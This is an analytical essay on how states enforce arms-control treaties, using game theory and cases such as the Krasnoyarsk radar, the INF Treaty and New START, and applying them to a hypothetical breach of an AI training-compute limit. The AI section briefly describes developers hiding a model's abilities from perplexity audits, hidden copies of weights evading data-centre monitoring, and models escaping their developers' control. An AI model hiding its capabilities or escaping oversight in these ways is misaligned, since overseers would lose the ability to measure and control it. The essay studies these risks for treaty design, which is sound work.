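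Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir discuss a solution in which the inspector announces a strategy and binds itself to it. If A commits itself to searching 51 per cent of the time, B loses 1.8 on average by cheating and complies every year. A pays almost nothing extra, but it must go on searching a state that it now expects to comply. A permanent inspectorate with a protected budget could keep this commitment. If a legislature cut the budget after a few years without violations, the original game would return and B would sometimes cheat again.

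### When the alarm is false

The calculation so far assumes that the injured state never penalises a state that complied. Let *f* be the chance that it does. A complying state then faces an expected penalty of *fP*, so cheating raises its expected penalty by only (*p* − *f*)*P*. With even odds of detection, a full offset and nothing to lose from the end of the agreement, the penalty has to exceed 80 if there are no false alarms, 100 if the chance of a false alarm is 10 per cent, and 200 if it is 30 per cent. At 50 per cent no penalty works, because the state is as likely to be penalised for complying as for cheating.

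Polinsky and Shavell reach the same result for courts, where wrongful convictions weaken deterrence just as wrongful acquittals do. A government that starts to act on weaker evidence may therefore deter less. Suppose it then catches 60 per cent of violations, up from 50, but its rate of false alarms rises from 10 per cent to 40. The penalty needed to deter cheating rises from 100 to 150. Lippitz and Strait describe the choice of how much evidence to require as a trade-off between missed violations and false accusations, which a government can avoid only by improving its monitoring.

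They expected on-site inspections to help mainly by clearing innocent states, and the effect on guilty ones was less certain. Once inspections are available, politicians may refuse to act on satellite evidence until an inspector confirms it, and the violator may refuse access or move the missiles before the inspector arrives. Inspections could therefore make the injured state less likely to respond to a real violation.

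Now suppose A's analysts wrongly report a forty-first submarine in B's fleet. A could offset the supposed gain by buying patrol aircraft for 15 units, and B would lose perhaps 10 because its legal submarines would be slightly easier to find. Or A could impose a three-year trade embargo that costs B 100 and A's own exporters 30. The mistaken offset would do 25 units of harm in total, and the mistaken penalty would do 130. When A learns of its mistake, it can use the aircraft elsewhere, but B cannot recover three years of trade. If B concludes that complying does not protect it from penalties and leaves an agreement worth 80 to each side, the total harm from the penalty rises to 290.

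Such mistakes would be fairly common. If B cheats one year in ten, and A's monitoring catches half of violations and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years when B complies, then nearly two alarms in three are false. That share rises as the threat deters more cheating, and if B never cheats, every accusation is false and every penalty falls on an innocent state.

The risk of false alarms is a strong reason to limit how long punishments last. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, counted imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation among the uncertainties that complicate efforts to slow an arms race. The harshest strategy in the repeated game, called the *grim strategy*, ends cooperation for good after any violation. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, an agreement that depends on the grim strategy will more likely than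 not collapse within 14 years, even if nobody cheats.

A state can instead suspend the agreement for a fixed period and then return to it. Downs and colleagues modelled this for two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent and perfect information about each other. A treaty that cut tariffs by 5 per cent needed a suspension of only two periods to deter cheating. Even a permanent suspension could not support a cut deeper than about 37 per cent. Longer suspensions therefore support more demanding agreements, but they also do more damage when a monitoring error triggers them.

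Combining an offset with a suspension works better than a long suspension alone, because the suspension can be shorter. In the earlier example, the gain is 100, the cost is 10 and the odds of detection are even. If the agreement is worth 40 a year to each side, and each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, A would have to suspend the agreement for seven years to deter B, or for three if it also fully offset B's gain. Those figures assume no false alarms. A 5 per cent chance of one each year makes the agreement less valuable and compliance less safe. The suspension then has to last 13 years without an offset and four with one, assuming a mistaken offset does B no harm. Over the long run, false alarms alone would keep the agreement suspended about 39 per cent of the time without an offset and 17 per cent with one.

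### Whether the injured state would carry out its threat

These calculations assume that the injured state carries out its threats. A potential violator may doubt this, and will usually doubt a penalty more than an offset, because the injured state needs the offset for its own safety. Suppose B thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that A will offset a violation it detects, but only a 25 per cent chance that A will impose a penalty. With even odds of detection and no loss from the end of the agreement, the threatened penalty has to exceed 360 to deter B, compared with 80 if B believed both threats completely. A larger threat may not help much, since B may find it even harder to believe.

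If punishing is expensive, B has good reason to doubt that A will do it. Polinsky and Shavell would add the cost of imposing a fine to the fine itself, so that the offender covers it. A state that imposes an embargo collects nothing and bears the cost itself. Suppose an embargo costs A 30 units and halves the yearly chance of another violation from 10 per cent to 5, and that each violation would do A 40 units of harm. The embargo then saves A an average of 2 units a year, starting next year. If A gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before, those savings are worth 18 units today, so A would lose 12 by punishing B. A might still do it if the example would also deter other states.

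Allies can share the burden, but Roberts observed that treaty members may be unwilling to help enforce a treaty when a violation does not endanger them. Penalties may also fail to hurt the people who made the decision. Polinsky and Shavell noted in 1998 that punitive damages against a company often fall on its shareholders and customers rather than on the guilty employees. An embargo can likewise impoverish a country's farmers while doing little harm to the leaders who ordered the violation, and *P* is then smaller than one would expect from the economic damage.

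Threatening to end the agreement has a similar weakness, because the injured state would lose the agreement too. After a violation, both governments might gain by resuming cooperation, so a violator that expects this to happen soon will not expect to lose much.

In Gan's model, a threat to resume development can fail to deter cheating if a race is too dangerous. With his illustrative payoffs, a country that discovers its rival's secret advance gets 1.0 by resuming development and 0.6 by staying paused, so its threat is believable. Gan then used the risks from the AI scenario on which he based the model, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leading country would rather let its rival pull ahead than join the race, so no amount of monitoring can deter the rival. He calculates that the threat becomes believable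 only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race less dangerous.

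## What happened when states offset, punished or pressed for compliance

Real governments do not know each other's payoffs, and few disputes over violations have lasted long enough to show which responses change a violator's mind. A 2018 study by Koch and colleagues compared four that had. The Naval Postgraduate School sponsored the study, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, funded it. Robert Joseph, one of the study's two senior reviewers, had worked on proliferation policy in President George W. Bush's White House, so the study assessed some policies he had helped make.

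The authors chose violations that nobody now disputes and that went on for years:

- Germany's evasion of the disarmament clauses of the Treaty of Versailles, from 1919 to 1935;
- the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, from 1983 to 1993;
- Iraq's obstruction of the disarmament that the UN Security Council ordered after the 1991 Gulf War, up to 2003;
- North Korea's nuclear programme, from 1992 to 2009.

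They ask the same twelve questions about each case. Some cover what kind of government the violator had, what it hoped to gain, what response it expected, and whether it had accepted the agreement willingly. Others cover whether the treaty or its inspections left gaps, how easily the violator could hide its actions, and whether the breach was blatant or ambiguous once discovered. The rest cover who responded and whether the enforcers agreed among themselves, what they tried, whether inducements helped penalties to work, how the violator fended them off, which side cared more, and why deterrence failed and compliance did or did not return.

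The prospect of a response did not prevent the violation in any of the four cases. Only the radar dispute ended peacefully with the violator back in compliance.

### Stakes and resolve

Koch and colleagues concluded that differences in stakes and resolve may matter most. In three of the cases, the violator usually cared more about continuing than the enforcers cared about stopping it. The German army wanted to make Germany a great power again, while Britain and France had tired of enforcing the treaty by 1927. Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-Il believed their regimes' survival was at stake, while France, Russia and China increasingly wanted to lift the sanctions on Iraq.

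In the same three cases, military threats were the most effective pressure, though they never secured full compliance. Germany conceded the most when Britain and France acted together and threatened to begin or prolong a military occupation. North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its declared nuclear facilities after the United States considered military action and offered economic help, but it secretly continued nuclear work. Iraq cooperated less after American and British air strikes in 1998 and more in November 2002, when it faced an invasion.

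Iraq suffered by far the worst consequences, but its case is awkward for advocates of punishment because it had already destroyed most of its forbidden weapons. It did so secretly soon after the 1991 war, but kept filing false declarations and obstructing inspectors. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003 and removed Saddam Hussein from power, partly because they believed that the weapons still existed.

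The finding about resolve is plausible but hard to test, because observers tend to judge resolve by who gave way. Koch and colleagues write that American and Soviet determination over the radar was about equal for most of the dispute, and that American resolve then "proved longer-lasting". This describes the outcome more than it explains it. To explain the outcome by resolve, they would have needed to measure resolve before either side gave way, for instance by what each government was giving up to hold its position.

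The choice of cases is a more serious limitation. All four begin with a violation, so they cannot show how often the fear of a response prevents one. The authors concede that a critic might call this a "skewed sample", but reply that agreements nobody has violated are very rare. This only partly answers the criticism, because a government has many chances to cheat on the same treaty and may be deterred from taking some of them. For example, the Soviet Union built an illegal radar but never built the nationwide missile defence that the ABM Treaty existed to prevent. Fear of the American response may have been one reason. Another, described in the study, is that Soviet leaders preferred to spend the money on offensive missiles.

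### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Building a large radar takes five to seven years, much longer than building the interceptor missiles it would guide. The negotiators of the ABM Treaty therefore regarded such radars as the best early sign that a country was preparing a nationwide defence. So they allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, and required them to face outwards. The Soviet side refused to give the United States a veto over large radars for other purposes, or even advance notice of them, so a radar for tracking satellites could be built anywhere.

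By the late 1970s, Soviet planners wanted to close a gap in their early warning of missiles from the north-east. Former Soviet officials say the planners first considered Norilsk, in the Arctic, where a radar would have been legal. But building on the permanently frozen ground there would have been difficult and expensive. They chose the site near Krasnoyarsk instead, apparently in 1979, knowing that a radar there would break the treaty. They expected the United States to find the radar quickly and to dismiss it as a technical violation.

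They were wrong on both counts. Construction probably began in 1981 or 1982. American analysts did not notice it until July 1983, even though the larger of the two main buildings would be more than 80 metres high when finished. The Reagan administration raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission within months.

Most earlier American complaints had concerned "gray" areas of the treaty, according to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), and the two countries had settled them by agreeing on clearer rules. Clearer rules would not have settled the dispute over the radar, which was plainly illegal if its purpose was early warning. The Soviet claim that it was for tracking satellites was weak, since the antenna pointed towards the horizon and could not see objects directly overhead. Soviet officials also argued that nobody could judge the radar's compliance until it was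 running. But Katayev (1986), a Communist Party official who worked on the defence industry, wrote in an internal reference note that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland.

American agencies agreed that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation but disagreed about why it mattered. The CIA judged in 1986 that the radar was mainly for detecting and tracking missiles. Defense Department officials thought the site ideal for directing interceptors in a future nationwide defence. Members of Congress who visited in 1987 thought the radar unsuitable for that, as do Podvig and Woolf. If they are right, the violation gave the Soviet Union little military advantage for the United States to offset.

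From 1985, the Soviet government tried to trade the radar for something:

- *October 1985.* It offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on its own large radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The United States replied that it was modernising older radars, as the treaty allowed.
- *November 1987.* An internal paper, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, set out fallback positions for Soviet negotiators. As a last resort, they could offer to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years.
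- *July 1988.* Soviet officials made much the same offer in public, and no longer mentioned Thule or Fylingdales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.
- *September 1988.* Mikhail Gorbachev proposed turning the station into an international centre for peaceful space research.

The United States rejected all of these and demanded that the Soviet Union tear the buildings down to their foundations. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become largely a matter of "face", because the Americans were determined to get an admission that the Soviets were unwilling to give. But American officials did look for ways to make dismantling easier to accept. The US State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz, suggested that the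 Soviet Union could salvage part of its investment for other uses and that the two governments could issue a joint statement on the ABM Treaty.

The Reagan administration was less consistent about the consequences. In March 1987 it declared that compliance with past commitments was an "essential prerequisite" for new agreements, but it signed the INF Treaty nine months later while the radar was still standing. In August 1988 it said that the radar made it impossible to conclude START. Defense Department officials wanted to declare a material breach of the ABM Treaty, hoping this would be a step toward leaving it. The State Department opposed this, and Reagan never declared one.

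Gorbachev gave way in September 1989, when he wrote to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said that Soviet political leaders had needed four years to discover the truth. Koch and colleagues do not believe him, because he had co-signed the November 1987 paper.

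Demolition of the radar began in the spring of 1990. In April 1992 the United States agreed in principle to let Russia turn what remained into a furniture factory, and by early 1993 the receiver building had shrunk from 19 storeys to five. Satellite images from 2017 showed that the whole radar was gone.

The Soviet Union had paid to build an enormous station and then to demolish it, and it still had the gap in its warning network. It was worse off than if it had built at Norilsk in the first place. The United States had asked only for correction, but the Soviet Union had spent so much on the violation that undoing it was also a considerable punishment.

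### Which pressure worked on the Soviet Union

The United States had no military programme to offset the radar, so offsetting can't explain much of the outcome. In May 1986 Reagan responded to Soviet violations in general by reaffirming his existing modernisation plans and SDI and speeding up work on an advanced cruise missile. He had announced SDI in March 1983, four months before anyone in Washington knew about the radar.

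SDI may have mattered in another way, though, by making the ABM Treaty more valuable to Soviet leaders and giving them more to lose from a violation that put it at risk. They hoped the treaty would restrain SDI, so they wanted a promise that the United States would not withdraw. For a time this gave them a reason to keep the radar as a bargaining chip, but the radar also gave American opponents of the treaty their best argument for leaving it. In his speech, Shevardnadze contrasted the violation with the Soviet Union's years of effort to preserve the treaty.

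There is little sign that penalties worked either. Reagan's main penalty was abandoning the SALT limits. He did this in response to all the Soviet violations together, so dismantling the radar would not have brought the limits back. More than three years passed before Gorbachev gave in. Koch and colleagues found no evidence that the administration had considered economic sanctions, and Weinberger's package contained nothing aimed at the radar.

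There is better evidence that withholding a new treaty worked. American and Soviet officials told The Washington Post that the Soviet Union was dismantling the radar to clear the way for START (*Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990). Arms Control Wonk (2019) also describes the radar as an important obstacle to a treaty that Gorbachev "wanted and needed". Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker about the decision at a meeting in Wyoming, where he also dropped the Soviet demand that START wait for an agreement restricting SDI. The Soviet government gave up two long-held positions at once, so it probably wanted the treaty badly.

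The United States did not have to enforce this condition very strictly. By early 1990 it had privately decided to sign START if the Soviet Union accepted the requirements for eliminating the radar and made reasonable progress. The two presidents signed in July 1991, before the demolition was finished. This relaxation rewarded a concession Gorbachev had already made. The signing of the INF Treaty in 1987, by contrast, had suggested that he might get new treaties without giving up the radar.

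Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American firmness and the rest mainly to the change of Soviet leadership. Neither alone can explain the timing, because the United States was about as firm in 1985 as in 1989, and Gorbachev defended the radar for more than four years. The two probably worked together. American firmness ruled out settlements with smaller Soviet concessions, such as leaving the station half-built in exchange for a halt at Fylingdales, while Gorbachev increasingly needed better relations with the West and lower military spending. Leonid Brezhnev, who put less value on what the United States was withholding, might well have kept the radar.

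### Russia and the INF Treaty

Pressure for compliance failed after Russia broke the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. The Obama administration publicly accused Russia in July 2014 and sought to bring it back into compliance and deny it any significant military advantage. That month a congressional subcommittee held a hearing under Iklé's old title, "After Detection—What?" In the hearing record, *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (House Armed Services Committee, 2015), former ambassador Steven Pifer cited Krasnoyarsk as a precedent for observing a treaty while pressing the other side to comply. Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state, also opposed leaving the treaty but was less hopeful about Russia. Russian officials had complained for about ten years that the treaty denied them missiles that neighbours such as China could have, and he thought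 they would welcome an American exit.

In December 2017 the Trump administration announced economic measures against organisations involved in making the missile, and began research, within the treaty's limits, on an American equivalent. It promised to end both if Russia complied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia still denied the violation. In October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, citing China's missiles as well as Russia's, so even full Russian compliance would have met only one of his objections. The treaty ended in August 2019. Withdrawal allowed the United States to match the Russian missile, but Defense Secretary James Mattis had said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage, and NATO declined to put new land-based nuclear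 missiles in Europe. Nor did withdrawal punish Russia much, if Rademaker was right that Russia wanted to be rid of the treaty. Russia kept the 9M729, and in 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

### New START

The American response to Russia's violation of New START was aimed more purely at restoring compliance. Russia refused an inspection in August 2022. The State Department found it noncompliant the following January, and President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation weeks later. Between March and June 2023, the United States stopped giving Russia its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces, notices about the status and location of missiles and launchers, and information from missile flight tests. It also revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the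 New START Treaty* (2023) called these steps "proportionate" and "reversible", as the law on countermeasures requires, and said such measures were meant to induce a return to compliance. The United States continued to observe the treaty's limits on warheads and delivery vehicles and to notify Russia of missile launches.

These measures restored equality, since each side now withheld roughly what the other did, but they gave Russia little reason to change course. Russia demanded American "efforts toward general de-escalation" related to the war in Ukraine before it would end the suspension, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. It was unlikely to drop that demand in exchange for data on American missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* quoted an American official as saying in June 2023 that Russia had "refused to change their current course".

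New START expired in February 2026 with the violations uncorrected. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had proposed that both countries temporarily keep to the old limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). When the three presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

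### Learning from six cases

| Case | Declared purpose | Main measures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, 1919–35 | Keep Germany disarmed | Inspections, threats of occupation, later concessions | Partial compliance, then open repudiation |
| Krasnoyarsk, 1983–93 | Have the radar dismantled | Diplomatic pressure, delay of START | Soviet Union dismantled the radar |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Verified disarmament | Sanctions, air strikes, invasion | Most weapons destroyed in secret; war |
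| North Korea, 1992–2009 | End the nuclear weapons programme | Aid, negotiations, sanctions | Withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty; nuclear tests |
| INF Treaty, 2014–19 | Return to compliance; no military advantage for Russia | Economic measures, missile research, exit | Russia kept the missile; treaty ended |
| New START, 2023–26 | Return to compliance | Reversible withholding of data and inspections | No return to compliance; treaty expired |

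One of the six violators returned to full compliance without a war. The six cases are not a random sample, and even if they were, this result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 64 per cent.

There is especially little evidence about punishment, because governments seldom tried it. Their stated aim was usually compliance, and they rarely imposed a loss that clearly exceeded the violator's gain. Iraq is the most obvious exception. Sanctions severely damaged North Korea's economy, but its leaders valued nuclear weapons so highly that the loss may still have been smaller than the gain.

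The poor record of the harshest measures also does not prove that they backfire. Governments tend to use them against the most stubborn violators, after milder measures have failed, so they would often accompany failure even if they helped somewhat. To separate the effect of the measures from the stubbornness of the violators, a researcher would need to compare similar violators that met with different responses, and the six disputes, spread over a century, do not allow that comparison.

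It is also hard to say whether punishment ends agreements. The injured state chose to end the INF Treaty, and New START expired on the date its negotiators had set. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty soon after the United States and its partners stopped sending it fuel oil, but by then it had been breaking its nuclear commitments for years. A state that faces a penalty can withdraw, as Canada did from the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, and that risk is probably greatest when the state already wants to leave.

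The most informative comparison is between the radar and the 9M729. Both were deliberate violations that Moscow denied for years while the United States demanded that it destroy what it had built. Gorbachev wanted START and hoped to preserve the ABM Treaty, so the United States could withhold START and cast doubt on the ABM Treaty's future. Putin showed little attachment to the INF Treaty, and the Trump administration offered him nothing he wanted more than the missile. The outcome therefore seems to depend less on how harsh the response is than on whether the injured state controls something the violator values. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union never finished the radar, while Russia had already deployed several battalions of the missile.

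## Can the gain from a forbidden AI training run be cancelled?

The Soviet Union demolished its radar near Krasnoyarsk and kept nothing of military value. State B, which trained a model with five times the permitted 10^24 operations, could back down as publicly and still keep most of what it gained. It would still have the model, its researchers would know how to train one of that size, and they could use it to help build the next. State A would need different measures to cancel these gains, and it would struggle to estimate the size of any of them.

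### What B has gained

A trained model is a file of numbers called *weights*, the parameters that training has adjusted. If B's model has the same ratio of data to parameters as the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, it has about 157 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 313 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. B can delete the file in front of inspectors, but they cannot be sure that nobody kept a copy.

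Monitoring data centres might not expose a copy either. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so five could hold the weights with some room to spare, and MIRI would let a facility with up to 16 go unmonitored. But a few chips can serve only a small team. To run thousands of copies of the model, B would need a large data centre, which inspectors are much more likely to find. A can therefore deny B most of the use of the weights without being certain that B has deleted them.

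B may also have trained a smaller model on the forbidden model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. The smaller model could stay under the ceiling and still get much of its ability from the overrun. A demand for deletion has to cover such models too.

A could match the weights by training an equal model once it had the data and code ready. Or B could give A a copy, which would end B's exclusive advantage without a second forbidden run.

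Research knowledge is harder to cancel, because B's researchers cannot unlearn it. Some of it comes only from large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts might make training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. B now knows which methods work well at 5 × 10^24 operations, and A's researchers cannot legally run the experiment they would need to find out.

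Developers guard this kind of knowledge closely. The evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

B could bring A level again by sharing what it learned. But the limit becomes harder to enforce on everyone as more people learn how to train a strong model with little compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that more actors can break an agreement as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls. They expect inspections for hidden facilities to fail before other controls do.

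A may already have equivalent knowledge that it has not used. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that if a limit restricts models but not research, developers will keep discovering better methods that they cannot fully apply. A developer that broke the limit could then very quickly reach the level it would have reached without one. B may therefore have gained more from its run than the operation count suggests, but A could also match that gain faster.

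The model's help with building its successor is the gain that changes most with time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly used to build their successors. B's model might write training code, run experiments and produce data. Suppose it speeds up B's research by 20 per cent. After five months B is a month further ahead, and after a year 2.4 months. An offset that was the right size when A discovered the run would soon be too small.

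If B deletes the weights, it loses the model's future help but keeps whatever the model has already contributed. Prompt deletion therefore cancels much more of the gain than deletion after a year of negotiations. A could match what B keeps by using its own permitted models more intensively, or defend itself against what B builds next.

### Turning operations into months

A could try to express B's excess as a lead in time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that developers' methods become about six times as efficient each year. A model that takes 6 × 10^24 operations today would then take 10^24 a year from now. If B used *r* times the permitted compute, and methods become *g* times as efficient each year, a state that stays at the ceiling reaches the same level after

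12 × ln *r* / ln *g* months

At the sixfold rate, B's fivefold overrun equals about eleven months of progress. A tenfold overrun would equal only about fifteen months, because progress compounds.

Eleven months could be a large gain. In 2025 MIRI thought that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A state that started six months behind and gained eleven would end up five months ahead.

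But the result depends heavily on how quickly methods improve:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fivefold overrun | Tenfold overrun |
|---|---|---|
| None | No catch-up | No catch-up |
| Threefold | 18 months | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 11 months | 15 months |
| Twelvefold | 8 months | 11 months |

The first row is relevant because MIRI's agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms. If those restrictions worked perfectly, A could not catch up by waiting, and B's lead would last until someone cancelled it. The sixfold figure comes from a period when developers kept training larger models. If some improvements work well only at large scale, as in Davidson's example, a state limited to 10^24 operations would improve more slowly than that, and B's lead would last longer.

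The conversion also assumes that B's methods are as good as A's. Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show that this is a risky assumption. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress and argued that compute was no longer a sufficient guide to a model's capabilities. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude took, and that Anthropic believed it trained more efficiently than its competitors (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)).

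If outsiders misjudged a company whose products anyone can buy and test, A could easily misjudge a secret programme. Suppose B's methods are three times as efficient as A's. B's run is then equivalent to 1.5 × 10^25 of A's operations, fifteen times what A may use, which puts B about eighteen months ahead. B's better methods would have put it seven months ahead even if it had complied. The violation added the other eleven, and a strict offset would cancel only those. A's officials might not want to separate the two gains, and would find it hard if they tried.

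Kaplan's figure is limited evidence. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the word "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. McCandlish himself still considered compute an important foundation for AI research. A can reasonably start from Kaplan's figure, but should not treat the answer as a measurement.

B's gain also depends on what it could already do lawfully. MIRI's agreement would let states keep using existing models. One of these is gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. MIRI estimates that its training took about 5 × 10^24 operations, the same as B's run. With methods a year newer, B's model might be as good as one that took 3 × 10^25 operations in 2025, but that could still be worse than the best models already available to B. If so, B would have gained training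 experience, and perhaps a model free of a foreign company's restrictions, but little new ability. If the ceiling were close to the frontier, a fivefold overrun would be more likely to produce a model with abilities not seen before.

A may thus have to choose a response when the lead could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to a year and a half.

### Measuring an excess of capability

A capability limit avoids this conversion, but only if the parties agree on a test. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. As a model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each possible next token. If the *N* tokens that actually appear had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the log-perplexity is

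−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

A lower score means better predictions. When researchers measure the score after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text, they also call it the model's *pretraining loss*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, while the company's latest models score below 0.8. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37 per cent to more than 45 per cent.

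Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, considered prediction central because developers' other techniques mostly use the intelligence that prediction produces. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expected further transformative capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wanted developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

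Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed the idea a week later and called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. The most damaging is that loss does not reflect *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the scores he cited, from an index Anthropic uses to combine many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5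 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

These comparisons are imperfect, since Anthropic tested the models in different configurations, but other evidence is consistent with them. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If B had made a similar improvement through reinforcement learning, A would have measured almost no excess and concluded that there was almost nothing to offset.

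Kaplan also thought that developers could make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing its real ability. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on such text would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick. To catch subtler ones, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden, and few governments would willingly give a rival that access.

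Finally, he objected that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thought more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic had evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. B might therefore obey the limit and build a more dangerous model as a result.

Even an honestly reported score can mislead, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 850. If one developer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the models score 0.85 and 0.68 per token. If scores below 0.70 are forbidden, the first model complies and the second is in breach. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, and Davidmanheim reports that OpenAI employees said the adjustment would not be hard. The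 parties would need to adopt it before a dispute, since afterwards each would prefer the method that favoured it.

Finally, nobody knows how many months of progress a given excess is worth. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the limit is 0.70 and B's model scores 0.68, the excess is worth eleven months of progress at the old rate but only about seven weeks at the new one. Radar Digital adds that measures of capability did not speed up as much, and that researchers do not agree on why.

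Kaplan wanted developers to track three things besides loss: the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. These are closer to what A needs to know, but they are hard to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Even though METR had privileged access to Anthropic, researchers at both organizations were still very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence. A would have to assess a rival that has good reason to mislead it.

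Perplexity could still be useful in a treaty. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they think it would slow development despite these faults. A measure can show that B exceeded an agreed limit and still be a poor guide to how much B gained. That inaccuracy is a serious problem for a government that wants to offset the gain, but much less of one if the government wants B to undo the breach.

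### When matching adds to the danger

Suppose A has solved these problems and knows exactly how good B's model is. Whether A should build an equal one depends on why the two states agreed to the limit.

A limit on missile submarines mainly protects a balance between two states. Each state fears the other's submarines, and if both go from 40 to 41, neither is much less safe. An AI limit could work the same way. If state A worries that state B will use a better model to break into A's computer networks or design better weapons, A can restore its position by training a model with the same abilities.

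The limit may instead exist because the model itself is dangerous, whoever owns it. It might escape its developers' control, or criminals might steal it and use it to make a biological weapon. B's model then endangers both countries. A could cancel B's lead by training a matching model, but that would add a second source of the danger the limit was supposed to prevent. If each model has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that engulfs both countries, the second model raises the risk from 5 per cent to 9.75 per cent.

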